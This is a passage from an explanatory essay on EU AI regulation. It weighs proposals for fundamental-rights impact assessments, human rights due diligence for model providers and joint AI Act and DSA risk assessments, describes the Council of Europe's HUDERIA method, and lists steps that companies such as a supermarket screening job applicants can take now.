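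This would require new legislation, and providers would have to examine many more risks without the filter that now keeps the list short. The authors reply that the thresholds can spare small companies. That is right, but it limits what the proposal achieves. If the compute threshold stayed where it is, a small image model or the protein model ESM3 would legally pose a systemic risk, but its provider would still not have to assess it. The reform therefore fixes the definition only for companies already covered, and people would still have to argue about where to set the threshold.

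A wider FRIA duty would help the supermarket's applicants most directly. The usual objection, that it would burden small employers, is a good one. If a FRIA costs €20,000, a supermarket chain that screens 100,000 people a year would pay 20 cents per applicant, while a café with 40 applicants would pay €500 per applicant. Legislators could address this by requiring a FRIA from any deployer that uses a high-risk system on more than, say, 10,000 people a year, which would keep the cost below €2 per person.

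Such a threshold would miss small deployers whose decisions are unusually harsh, such as a private landlord association that shares a blacklist. Political conditions are also unfavorable to the proposal, since the EU has just spent a year postponing the existing duty.

Another idea is to require model providers to carry out human rights due diligence. Under the UN's principles for business, this means that a company continually looks for harm to people across its operations and business relationships, addresses the most severe harm first, and reports publicly. Unlike in the model assessment, the company does not first have to decide whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities. This process would have led xAI directly to consider harm to the people in the photos.

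The weakness of due diligence is that it can produce a lot of paperwork, so a regulator would need to insist on a few checkable results, such as which launches the company delayed or changed. Covering risks "across its business relationships" would also be hard for a provider whose model has thousands of business customers, most of which it knows only through invoices. Defenders can answer that the duty is to prioritise, and that a provider should do more where it has more control. Orrin could reasonably examine its 50 largest customers and every product in its own group. For a model that anyone can download, the provider would have to rely mostly on tests before release.

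Finally, Hacker and colleagues want companies to combine the AI Act and DSA assessments when a model is part of a very large platform. The platform's assessment would cover how the AI changes each existing risk, and the model's assessment would cover the platform it runs on. The company would then look for dangers that arise only from the combination, such as the 10 million views in Orrin's network.

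Companies may object that this doubles the work and exposes them to two penalties for one mistake. But where a single group owns both products, one joint file could replace two separate ones, and the Omnibus already requires the authorities to take account of each other's fines. The main obstacle is the rule on consent, because a joint assessment loses much of its value if the officials enforcing one law cannot use what the company told those enforcing the other. This reform should therefore include an exception to that rule for joint files. Of all the proposals, this one fits the Grok case best, though it would not affect the nudifier sites.

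### HUDERIA, a method for both levels

In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers both building an AI system and using it. The method is voluntary guidance and supports the Council's treaty on AI.

The assessor first analyses the context, including what the system is for, how it was designed and trained, and where it will be used, and decides whether a fuller assessment is worthwhile. The assessor then consults the people the system could affect and rates each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. A mitigation plan follows, and the assessor repeats the work as the system or its setting changes.

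For the hospital that screens nurses with a tool built on Orrin 2, the context analysis would cover Orrin's training choices and the hospital's cut-off score in one document. Under the AI Act, different companies cover these in separate assessments for different authorities. HUDERIA also includes effects on democracy, which a deployer could easily miss if it examined one right at a time.

But the method cannot make Orrin answer the hospital's questions, so even an assessor who follows it fully may have to write "unknown" beside the training data. It is more useful as a shared outline in which a developer, a software firm and a deployer could each fill in the part they know.

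### What an assessor can do now

Nothing in present law prevents a company from assessing more than it must. Several steps are already available:

- A model provider can treat sexual images or discrimination as a systemic risk, set a limit and publish it, even if it doubts that the legal definition requires this.
- A company that owns both a model and a very large platform can name the AI tool in its DSA report and agree in advance that both groups of officials may use the information.
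- A software firm can sign the written agreement with its model supplier that Article 25(4) will require from December 2027, and ask for bias results in it.
- A private employer can carry out a FRIA with the Commission's draft template, or use the four-level method for EU-funded researchers that Rijo describes.
- Any deployer that already has a DPIA can copy the relevant parts into its FRIA or refer to them, as the amended Article 27(4) expressly allows.

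The supermarket could start with the name-swap test that the hospital ran on old applications. If the supermarket later has to check real decisions, the Omnibus rule on sensitive data already applies.

The supermarket's lawyers may advise against all this, because a rejected applicant could use a bad result in court. The risk is real, but the bias exists whether or not anyone measures it. A company that found a gap and closed it is in a much better position than one that never looked, while one that finds a gap and keeps using the tool unchanged is in the worst position. The supermarket should therefore decide, before it runs the test, who has the authority to change the cut-off or suspend the tool.
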